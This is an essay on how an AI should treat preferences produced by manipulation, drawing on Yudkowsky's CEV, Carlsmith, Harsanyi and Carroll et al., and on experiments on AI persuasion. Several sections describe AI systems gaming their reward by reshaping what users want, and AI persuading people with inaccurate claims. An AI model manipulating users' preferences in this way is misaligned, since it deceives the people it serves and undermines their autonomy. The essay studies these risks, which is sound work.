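The last condition, having grown up farther together, is there because people influence each other. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate what a person would decide alone in a padded cell, partly because other people can make us nicer. If Ilse grew up farther with only her old classmates, they might reinforce each other's contempt. But his proposal covers all of humanity, so she would also grow up with people from the neighbouring country, some of whom she played with at eight. This is a safeguard against values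 that a single government installed, because most of the world never took that government's history course.

It helps less with Ruth. People in very different cultures want status, so more company won't necessarily stop her wanting it. After long enough among people who admire generous hosts or good gardeners, she might look for status there instead of in a partnership. If the firm only directed a wish she already had, extrapolation would then have removed what the firm contributed. But if the firm created her wish for rank, she might keep it and want to outrank her new friends too.

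Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation could leave out social influences that people judge not worth including, such as the most appealing trash television. A ministry's propaganda would be an obvious candidate. But someone has to make that judgement, and Ilse might not exclude the propaganda, because she thinks the ministry did its duty.

### The order of reflection

Even if we knew exactly what each condition does to Ilse, the result could depend on which one comes first. Suppose that her pride in dominance has a strength of 3 and her sympathy for the neighbours a strength of 2. Learning in detail what the war does to them lowers her pride by as much as she sympathises with them. She also wishes she were single-minded, so becoming the person she wishes to be removes whichever of the two feelings is weaker at the time. Writing her pride first and her sympathy second, we get:

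$$\text{facts first: }(3,2)\to(1,2)\to(0,2)$$

$$\text{ideal first: }(3,2)\to(3,0)\to(3,0)$$

If she learns the facts first, her pride falls below her sympathy, and she becomes someone with no wish to dominate anyone. If she first becomes the person she wishes to be, she loses her sympathy, and the facts no longer affect her. Her starting feelings, the facts and her ideal are the same in both cases. Each of the resulting women would probably approve of how she got there and think the other had made a terrible mistake.

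Something similar could happen to Ruth. Suppose a retired partner tells her that he hardly knew his children. If she hears this while she still misses her friends, she may decide she wants to care less about rank. If she has already become as driven as she wanted to be, she may just think he was weak.

Yudkowsky fixes part of the order of evaluation. The AI would first work out whether Fred wants a particular desire to count, then what kind of AI his extrapolated wishes favour. Yudkowsky would also accept a rule that tries a second order if the first doesn't bring people's wishes into agreement. But an order that produces agreement may not remove the preferences a ministry or firm installed. If both orders produced agreement, the AI would use whichever its programmers had told it to try first.

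The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that such differences might persist even in people who eventually learn everything. In *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021), he points out that someone who reads a certain novel or has a certain experience early may end up with very different values from someone who comes to it late. A more recent forum post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, similarly objects that it is very hard to be sure CEV would converge, or that there is only one result it could converge on.

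The post proposes using evolutionary psychology to define human values instead. This might exclude Ilse's contempt for a particular neighbour and Ruth's attachment to a job title, since neither could have evolved. But it would probably keep the group loyalty and the desire for status that the ministry and the firm used.

### When extrapolated wishes conflict

Yudkowsky expected some wishes to be hard to extrapolate, and defined three quantities to describe why. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* is how far they contradict themselves, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If nothing settles the order in which Ilse should reflect, her extrapolated wishes about the neighbours have a large spread.

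Yudkowsky warns people against extrapolating each other's wishes over more than a short distance. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be doing what that person really wants. He would let an AI extrapolate further, but only under rules that make it cautious.

The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people strongly disagree. A clear, strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying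 the cheesecakes we have.

The AI should keep the options open and wait where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should not guess. A young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

Under these rules, Ilse's pride could survive every condition and still not affect what the AI does. The people she wants to dominate would strongly object, and their own jingoists would want to dominate her. Yudkowsky thinks hatreds generally cancel out like this, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Wishes for rank should cancel out too, since Ruth and her colleagues can't all outrank each other.

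This is probably CEV's greatest advantage in dealing with installed preferences, because nobody has to know who installed what. A value that benefits one group and harms another usually has opponents. But the rules don't protect against a value that almost everyone has acquired. If schools and employers had convinced nearly everyone that people without jobs deserve less respect, and this belief survived extrapolation, the AI would find strong agreement and very little opposition.

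Yudkowsky discusses a similar danger, that perhaps 80 percent of humanity would still be selfish after extrapolation and would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He calls this a real possibility, but refuses to have the programmers rule it out in advance, because he thinks that programmers who fixed the outcome would be taking over the world. He would let a "Last Judge" look at the result and switch the AI off, but not change what it does. The judge might catch an outcome that horrifies any decent person today, but would be less likely to catch a mistake that he or she had learned from childhood along with everyone else.

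It is also unclear how firmly Yudkowsky held to these rules. Two days after writing the original text, he decided that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant world for people to live in. He moved the rules about agreement into the second of these and said that the starting procedure might include them only under certain conditions. If it left them out, the neighbours would have less protection from people like Ilse than the rules seem to offer.

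### When someone else installed the ideal

People get many of their ideals from the same sources as their other values. The academy also taught Tomas what an admirable man is like, and he has measured himself against that ideal ever since. If an AI works out what such people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be, the result may be even closer to what the installer wanted than their current preferences are.

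Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolation has to begin with people's present ideals. When a reader suggested that a few unusually wise people might have better wishes than everyone else, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can only learn what counts as wise from how people judge wisdom now. It could work out how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then how those wiser people would define it, and so on. But the process has to start from "the foothills of your current self", and in Ilse's case the ministry shaped the ideals she has now.

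His main safeguard is to include everyone. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to worry about getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs, and to extrapolate from the whole world instead of just from Muslims. They would give him the same advice, since they think he is the one with terrible values. This is a good argument when two sides distrust each other's upbringing, but it has less force against a mistake that both sides grew up with.

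Yudkowsky also points out how much people's moral views have improved over the last few thousand years. Societies that taught every child to accept slavery still produced people who rejected it, so a corrupt upbringing doesn't determine what people will conclude on reflection. But much of the pressure for abolition came from enslaved people who resisted and described what had happened to them. This suggests that people who grew up with a shared mistake need to hear from those it harms, because thinking harder by themselves may not be enough. "Growing up farther together" could let them do so if the extrapolation represents those people realistically.

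Carlsmith's essay is about the more general view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. Defenders of this view have to say which idealization they mean. Carlsmith doubts that full information is enough, because someone who knows everything still has to decide between conflicting values. Another option is to use whatever way of reflecting the person now prefers, but people may be torn or mistaken about how to reflect. Ilse, for example, might prefer to consult only patriotic historians.

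We could also use the way of reflecting that she would choose after reflecting. Carlsmith objects that this test is circular and that far too many processes would pass it. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, they could probably also make you believe the brainwashing had enlightened you. An extrapolated self's approval of the extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that it went well, just as Beth's approval of her new life is weak evidence that it suits her.

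It may help to extrapolate in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next. Carlsmith says he would find it hard to trust a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world he couldn't understand. He has more trust in an imaginary ghost of himself that can go anywhere and take as long as it likes, but is not much cleverer than he is. Staying close to the original person makes it easier to notice if something has gone badly wrong. But small steps are less useful against the kind of influence Ruth's firm has had on her, because she became ambitious in small steps too, approving each month of staying a little later than the month before.

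Carlsmith concludes that none of these hypothetical selves has the final say. They are more like advisers, and each person has to decide which of them to listen to. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject this self, even if every way of idealizing him led to it. Ruth could likewise learn that her extrapolated self is a managing partner with no friends, and take that as a reason to leave the firm.

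Ruth would still be using values that other people had helped to give her, but she would have a chance to refuse. Yudkowsky leaves people some of this freedom, since he denies that a CEV would have moral authority and says he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. But an AI would act on the result whether or not Ruth agreed, and its designers would have to choose a procedure before she could object. In Ilse's case, they would have to decide whether she learns about the shelled villages before or after she becomes the patriot she wants to be.

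## How an AI should treat a preference produced by manipulation

An AI assistant can't wait for philosophers to agree on how to extrapolate its user's values, because the user wants help today. Suppose Ilse asks her assistant to help her campaign for annexing the neighbouring country's ports, and Ruth asks hers to keep her evenings free for work. Both preferences came from manipulation. The ministry taught Ilse's class made-up history, and the partners at Ruth's firm led her to expect promotions they never intended to grant. The table shows what the assistants would do under five policies.

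| Policy | Ilse's assistant | Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Count the preference at face value | Writes her leaflets | Keeps all her evenings free for work |
| Give it less weight | Puts her other projects first | Keeps some of them free for work |
| Exclude it | Refuses to help | Plans her week as if she didn't care about rank |
| Restore the earlier values | Tries to bring back her childhood feelings about the neighbours | Tries to make her care as little about rank as on her first day |
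| Explain where it came from and let her decide | Shows her the ministry's plans, then does what she asks | Shows her the partners' memo, then does what she asks |

### Taking the preference at face value

The case for the first policy is that nobody but Ruth is entitled to say what is good for her. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), called this principle *preference autonomy*. He wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for a person can only be her own wants and preferences. On his view, saying that Ruth wants something bad for her can only mean that it conflicts with preferences she has at some deeper level. An assistant that takes her at her word also avoids the risk of misjudging where her ambition came from.

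But Harsanyi's own theory counts only a person's *true* preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in the best state of mind for choosing. He distinguished these from her *manifest* preferences, which show in her behaviour and may depend on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. If Ruth stays late because she believes the partners' promises, her true preference may well be to go home.

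Counting manifest preferences also rewards manipulation. Suppose a city's AI planner schedules trains to suit residents' preferences, and Ruth's firm has made five hundred employees want to work until eleven at night. The city will then pay for late trains that mainly benefit the firm, and other firms will have a reason to manipulate their own staff in the same way.

The AI might even do the manipulating itself. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. She thinks the second way sometimes seems morally right, and most people would agree when it means helping a man who has lost a leg stop longing for his old sport. But an AI that aims only to satisfy preferences will use whichever way is easier, and making Ruth content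 with never becoming a partner may be much easier than helping her become one.

### When the AI can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, formalizes this problem. Researchers usually model an AI's decisions with a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores what happens. The AI looks for the actions with the highest expected total score. The reward function is fixed, so the model assumes that what people want never changes.

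Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. At time $t$ the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and she scores events with the reward function $R_{\theta_t}$. The AI's action $a_t$ affects both the next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, and the person's next cognitive state, with probability

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

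An AI in this model can therefore raise its score by changing the person who gives it.

In the paper's main example, an AI decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would score each showing at −100. But a single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing always scores 0, and that the AI has three turns. Its total then depends on which Bob does the scoring:

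| Whose scores count | Never show them | Show them every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | +300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |

The AI should never show Bob conspiracy theories if it is serving the earlier Bob, but it should show them every time if it is serving the later Bob, or Bob as he is at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

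The scores don't show that the AI should serve the earlier Bob, though that may seem obvious. Suppose instead that Bob dreads swimming lessons, but after the first one he loves them for as long as he keeps going. All the scores could be the same, yet now it seems better to serve the later Bob. According to the paper, changing the story can reverse our judgement without changing the mathematics. To distinguish manipulation from teaching, an AI would need information that the scores leave out, such as how the change came about.

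Serving the earlier self is also much less attractive if the manipulation happened before the person got the AI. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gets the AI. By his initial standards, it should keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he loses interest. Similarly, an AI that always served the preferences Ilse had when she bought it would try to preserve what the ministry instilled in her, even if she began to doubt it.

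An initial ambition can be a bad guide even without manipulation. In an example the paper adapts from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI serving his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was. Ruth's assistant could similarly leave her unhappy by getting her a partnership.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI might have in such situations, and found problems with all of them. One is to always use a single "privileged" reward function. They put coherent extrapolated volition in this category. This works well if the designers pick the right function, but it gives them no way to identify that function. The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case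 this rules out any action. Ruth's assistant could fix her printer, but it probably couldn't try to change how she spends her evenings.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either limit an AI to help that no version of the person would object to, which often means not helping, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. They assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences change, so learning more about people would not remove this dilemma. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem in theory.

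### Giving the preference less weight

Giving a preference less weight is attractive when we are unsure how far manipulation shaped it, or whether it suits the person anyway. Ruth gives up twenty hours of free time each week, eight of them to outrank people. If her assistant thinks there is an even chance that her wish to outrank people reflects only the firm's influence, it could halve those eight hours and plan for her to give up sixteen in total.

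Discounting a preference works only if getting part of what it asks for is still worthwhile. If the firm promotes only people who give up all twenty hours, and Ruth gives up only some of them, she will lose her chance of a partnership and still see very little of her friends. She would probably prefer either of the other plans. A discount makes more sense for choices she can revise, such as whether to try shorter hours for a month before deciding about the next.

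For Ilse the policy is much worse, because discounted preferences still add up. Suppose a public AI system compares the total strength of people's wishes. Sixty million citizens want to dominate the neighbouring country with a strength of 3 each, and its five million inhabitants object with a strength of 15 each. At full weight the citizens win by 180 million to 75 million. If the system halves the weight of their wish because the ministry installed it, they still win by 90 million to 75 million. A larger discount would protect these neighbours, but if the wish keeps any weight at all, a small enough country would still lose.

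### Excluding hostile preferences

Harsanyi would give Ilse's wish no weight, even if it passed his test for true preferences. He excluded every clearly antisocial preference, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his utilitarian theory, our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. Ilse would remain a member of the moral community, and her non-hostile preferences, such as her wish for a good local hospital, would count as much as anyone's.

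This reason would apply equally if the ministry had played no part and Ilse had come to despise the neighbours after years of independent study. An AI could therefore exclude her wish without knowing how she came to have it. That is a great advantage, because it is very hard to show that anyone installed a person's jingoism.

But some jingoists feel no ill will. A Victorian imperialist might sincerely have believed that British rule was good for the people Britain conquered, and it isn't clear that Harsanyi's list covers him. Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's broader distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but says Nelson gave no clear way of telling them apart.

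*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) describes two kinds of filter for decision-makers. An *output filter* counts every preference but forbids certain results, as a constitutional right does. Such a filter would stop the well-meaning imperialist, because the neighbours have a right to govern themselves whatever his motives are. An *input filter* refuses to count certain preferences at all. Goodin thinks we need input filters too, because counting a degrading preference already shows disrespect for the people it degrades. If a public AI system counted Ilse's contempt and only then noticed that a treaty protected the neighbours, it would have treated their humiliation as a benefit. An AI can use both filters, and jingoism seems to be a good reason to do so.

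Goodin hopes to justify much of this laundering by appealing to other things the person wants. For example, Ilse might agree to give up her wish if jingoists in the neighbouring country gave up theirs, though she would have less reason to agree if her country were much stronger. Goodin also uses Jon Elster's reading of Hegel, in which a master can't get real recognition from a slave he treats as a thing, just as a nation would look ridiculous if it sought diplomatic recognition from its own colony. So if Ilse wants the neighbours to acknowledge her country's greatness, she has a reason to want them free. But she may only want their ports and not care what they think. Harsanyi's reason is more reliable because it doesn't depend on Ilse having a hidden wish for respect.

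Nothing similar applies to career ambition. Ruth's wish to outrank people differs from the envy on Harsanyi's list, though the two may sound close. A runner who wants to win also wants everyone else to finish behind her, and her coach can help her without wishing them harm. If Ruth began to hide her colleagues' files, her assistant should refuse to help with that but could still help with the rest. Goodin's idea of mutual restraint might justify a rule that everyone at the firm goes home at six, if the trainees would all prefer it. Such a rule would limit how they compete without treating anyone's wish for a partnership as illegitimate.

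An AI could therefore exclude Ruth's ambition only on the basis of where the ambition came from. Her assistant would then plan her weeks as though something she had worked towards for years did not matter, and she might find out only after missing the promotion. The policy would also be easy to abuse. A government that wanted to ignore a protest movement could claim that foreign agents had manipulated the protesters, and an AI that excluded all manipulated preferences would disregard what the protesters wanted if it believed the claim.

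### Restoring the earlier values

It can seem that people should get back values taken from them by manipulation, just as they should get back a stolen bicycle. The case for restoration is strongest for Beth, whose dean had brainwashers replace values that she had spent years refining. If someone could reverse the process the next morning, her old self would have a strong claim to be restored. Her new self would object, but it is one day old and exists only because of what the dean did.

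The case for restoring Beth's old values is much weaker ten years later. By then she has students, friends and half-finished books that she cares about because of her new values. Restoring the old ones would repeat the original wrong, because a second team of brainwashers would have to override her while she begged them not to.

Many manipulated people have no earlier adult values to restore. Ilse was nine when the history course began, and nobody should give a grown woman the values she had at eight. Ruth was an adult when she joined the firm, but she has changed since then for good reasons as well as bad ones. She may care more about justice because of a client she defended, and an AI that restored the values she had on her first day would undo that change too.

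It matters a great deal whether the person asked for help before their preferences changed. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her a burger. Her first instruction gives the assistant some reason to hesitate, which it wouldn't have if it had made up the rule itself. If Ruth had written in her first week that she never wanted to become someone who forgets her friends' birthdays, her assistant could show her the note and let her decide what to do.

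### Telling people and letting them decide

The last policy has the advantage of keeping Ruth in charge of her own life, and it doesn't require the assistant to know whether she should leave or stay. Once she has read the partners' memo, she can change her plans and leave for reasons she can examine, or at least stay knowing what she is staying for.

The assistant still has to be careful about what it tells her. It may have good evidence that the partners wrote the memo, but much weaker evidence that the memo explains her ambition, which could also have come from her parents or from a wish for status that most people share. She can check the fact that the partners don't intend to promote her, but the claim that her ambition isn't really hers is a theory. An assistant could also steer her by being selective. If it often mentioned where her ambition came from, but never that she learned to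 value free evenings from a father who hated his job, it would be pushing her to quit.

Telling people the truth may also have no effect. Beth might thank the dean, and Ilse might think that the ministry did its duty. In Ruth's case this is acceptable, because most of the harm would fall on her if she is wrong. Ilse's mistake would harm her neighbours, who can't be expected to wait while she thinks it over. Her assistant should show her the ministry's plans if she is willing to look at them, but it shouldn't write the leaflets, whatever she decides. So it seems best to tell people the truth and let them decide when a preference mainly concerns their own lives, and to exclude preferences for dominating others whether or not anyone installed them.

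### Following the norms of a role

Perhaps an AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll wrote with Tan Zhi-Xuan and two other researchers, argues that the standard theory of rational choice explains how to act on preferences but not which preferences are acceptable or where they should come from.

The paper proposes aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms. Different systems would follow different norms, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one goal for one powerful AI.

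Human professions already work somewhat like this. A good accountant will help a client whose ambition she finds rather sad, but she won't help him hide money from his wife. She doesn't need to know who made him ambitious to do either. Ruth's calendar assistant could keep her evenings free and perhaps mention that she has cancelled on the same friend four times. An AI careers adviser would owe her more, including an honest estimate of her chances of making partner. If the neighbours had a say in the norms, no assistant in Ilse's country would help anyone seize the neighbours' ports.

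Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to reduce an AI's own reasons to manipulate people. An assistant that earns more reward from easy requests could gain by persuading its user to make them. They suggest building systems that have preferences about how to carry out each task, but not about which task they get. They warn that an AI with a complete ranking of careers might manipulate undecided people into the ones it ranks highest.

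The proposal's weak point is the negotiation. Ruth's firm would have a stake in the norms for office assistants, and far more money than its trainees to spend on shaping those norms. Trainees who have learned to admire long hours might freely agree that a good assistant protects working time. Bernard Williams's principle would then apply, since the firm couldn't justify its power by citing agreement that the same power had produced. Norms can come from manipulation as easily as preferences can, but they have the advantage of being public. A trade union or a journalist can challenge a norm for office assistants, whereas nobody outside Ruth's office may ever learn how her assistant weighs her ambition.

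### An AI that corrects values

An AI that tried to rid Ilse of her jingoism would be shaping her values just as the ministry did, perhaps with better motives and almost certainly with more skill. C. S. Lewis described this kind of danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that whenever humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others. If one generation learned to control human nature, a few hundred planners, whom he called the *conditioners*, could decide what everyone born after them would value. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have determined how people would use those machines.

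Parents and teachers have always shaped children's values, but Lewis thought they were once bound by the same moral law they taught. He imagined a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is like a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. If he doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who treats his birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". The poultry-keeper comparison fits Ilse's ministry if its officials didn't believe their own history course.

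In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith notes that the programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition look rather like the conditioners. Including everyone alive would spread the power more widely, but one generation would still shape the values of all later ones.

Lewis believed that without an objective moral law, anyone who deliberately shapes other people's values is a tyrant. Carlsmith disagrees. Parents have to shape small children, who don't yet have settled values to consult, and adults are always changing each other through friendship, art and argument. He thinks it matters whether people consent, understand what they are getting into and are free to refuse, and what method the other person uses. He is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain directly.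 He also doesn't think that objectively correct values would justify imposing them by any method, since Christians can believe in their religion without approving of inquisitions.

By these standards, Ruth's assistant may argue with her about her hours if she is willing to listen, but it may not secretly fill her calendar with reminders of old friends chosen to make her homesick. Ilse's assistant may offer her letters from people in the neighbouring country, but it may not add sympathetic stories about them to her news without telling her.

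Carlsmith allows direct interference in an extreme case. A Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may use it, because you would be entitled to shoot him dead if you had bullets. The dart is justified because he is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from yours, so you couldn't use it on a law-abiding man who spends his weekends stacking paperclips in his garden.

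This helps to explain why Ammann can reasonably refuse to press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. The dart changes one man who is about to kill, whereas the button would change billions of people who aren't threatening anybody. Someone could therefore use the dart but refuse to press the button. The man Carlsmith describes is more like a general about to shell a village than like Ilse with her leaflets.

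But refusing to correct people can also harm others. If the war that Ilse supports goes ahead, people who never took her history course will die in it. An AI can do a lot about this without changing her, by refusing to write her leaflets or plan attacks, and by giving her wish for domination no weight in public decisions. The neighbours need her country to leave them alone, and they care much less whether Ilse is still proud.

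The harm to the manipulated person is harder to avoid. If her assistant never mentions the memo, Ruth may spend fifteen years working for a promotion that the partners have already decided not to give her, and she can't get those years back. Even if her assistant stayed silent, the firm would keep influencing her by encouraging her. Carlsmith similarly says that if we decline to influence future generations' values, we leave those values to chance and to whoever is still trying to influence them.

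Still, an AI that corrected people's values could do more damage than a ministry. Different governments and firms install different values, so people in one country can often see what has gone wrong in another. If one AI system corrected the values of hundreds of millions of people, it could make the same mistake everywhere and leave few people able to recognise it. The more people rely on a system, the more reluctant it should be to change what they care about, even when it has good evidence that someone has manipulated them.

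An AI can't fully exercise this restraint with children. An AI tutor that teaches history to nine-year-olds will affect how they feel about the neighbouring country whatever it tells them, and if it avoids the subject, they will hear only the ministry's version. It could at least give them letters from both sides of the border and show them how historians decide which ones to trust, so that as adults they could still find out if the tutor had been wrong.

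## How AI changes the means and motives for shaping values

The ministry that taught Ilse to despise her neighbours needed textbooks, teachers and years of compulsory lessons. An AI that can change people's minds in a ten-minute conversation would let a ministry reach adults too, and try again next month if the first attempt failed. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what rulers would do with public opinion if changing it became easy.

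### When it pays to change opinion

In the model, a governing elite chooses between two policies. Circumstances determine which one it prefers in each period, and it can adopt that policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to move opinion, but each additional point costs more than the last, since winning over a few people is much easier than winning over a whole society.

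In the last period the elite has no future to plan for. If most people already support its policy, it does nothing. Otherwise it compares the benefit of getting its way with the cost of raising support from its present share, $p$, to one half. Suppose that the benefit is 1 and the cost is $k$ times the square of the shift. The elite then acts only if

$$k\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2<1,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

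If $k$ is 25, the cutoff is 30 percent. Raising support from 40 percent costs 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, so the elite gains by doing it, but raising it from 20 percent would cost 2.25. At exactly 30 percent, the cost equals the benefit and the elite does not act. If better technology reduces $k$ to 9, the cutoff falls to about 17 percent. Raising support from 20 percent then costs only 0.81, so the elite now gains by campaigning for a policy that four in five people oppose.

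An elite that expects to stay in power also has to plan for the chance that its preferred policy will change. Kunievsky proves that such an elite never pushes opinion away from an even split and often pushes towards one, because it can move a divided public cheaply in either direction. Suppose that $k$ is 9 and that 70 percent of people support the policy the elite prefers this year. Next year is the last, and there is an even chance that the elite will then prefer the other policy. If it leaves opinion alone this year, bringing support down to half next year would cost 0.36, so the expected cost is 0.18. Lowering support to 63 percent now costs 0.04 and reduces that expected cost to 0.08. The elite therefore spends to weaken support for its own policy, and cheaper persuasion makes opinion move towards an even split faster.

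Competition can reverse the effect. If two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power, a divided public is also easy for the next government to move. Today's government may therefore prefer to push support so high that its rival won't find it worthwhile to reverse. That takes 70 percent support when $k$ is 25, 83 percent when $k$ is 9, and unanimous support when $k$ is 4. Below 4, the rival would find it worthwhile to win over even a unanimous public. This fits Kunievsky's simulations of long rivalries, in which expensive persuasion can preserve a broad consensus but cheap persuasion leads to an even split.

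The model is about support for policies, which may depend on a false belief as easily as on a deeper value. Kunievsky does not specify whether the elite informs, pays or educates people, or even whether it is selfish. He also does not estimate how much AI has reduced $k$, so we have to turn to experiments for that.

### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved ratings by nearly 12 points relative to a control group. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it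 had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

An elite wouldn't need the largest model or a file on every citizen to persuade people. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. A small, openly available model gained much more when it drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

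*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people over 18,978 text conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. After 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they may have improved slightly, but they remained about four points behind.

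The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This is evidence against the idea that competition between arguments will expose the false ones, at least within a single conversation.

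The advantage also held when people were giving away real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

But the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 people who had discussed policies between five and ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fundraising study's follow-up, after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

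This fading matters for Kunievsky's model, in which opinion stays where the elite leaves it until someone spends resources to move it again. If most of a shift disappears within a year, an elite gains little by dividing the public now in case its plans change next year. It would do better to wait and persuade people just before it needs their support. It could also keep repeating the conversation, though these experiments don't show whether repetition would make the effect last. The elite would also have to spend resources on getting people's attention, since the participants were paid volunteers and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes.

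### Whether the experiments changed values

Most of these results can be explained without any change in values. Since the AI's advantage came largely from making more factual claims, much of the effect was probably to change people's beliefs about how to achieve what they already valued. The fundraising AI had instructions to explain what a small gift achieves, which would appeal to people who already cared about children.

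Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For half the scenarios, it argued that the act was less wrong if they had rated it above 5, and more wrong if below 5. For the other half, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

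Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. Among the 26 people with follow-up data whose low ratings it tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for high ratings, which it tried to lower, fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

A problem with this design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, even without persuasion. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so these shifts could cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger study in which the chatbot also pushed people towards the extremes would be more convincing.

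Even if the shift is real, a judgement about one manager isn't a value. Someone may excuse him after hearing that the relative needed a second chance, and still value fairness as much as before. The participants' views on punishment also changed much less consistently. They found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but they may still have noticed that one was arguing with them.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values most directly, in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to complete a standard values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, most participants talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before giving advice. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations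 written by AI.

People who talked to an AI gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than people who only read. The change came mainly from *self-enhancement*, the group of values that includes achievement and power. The effect was small to medium, at 0.3 to 0.4 points on the questionnaire's scale, and had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI. Rahman and colleagues interpret it as a change in which values were active at that moment, and expect a person's underlying priorities to change only over years.

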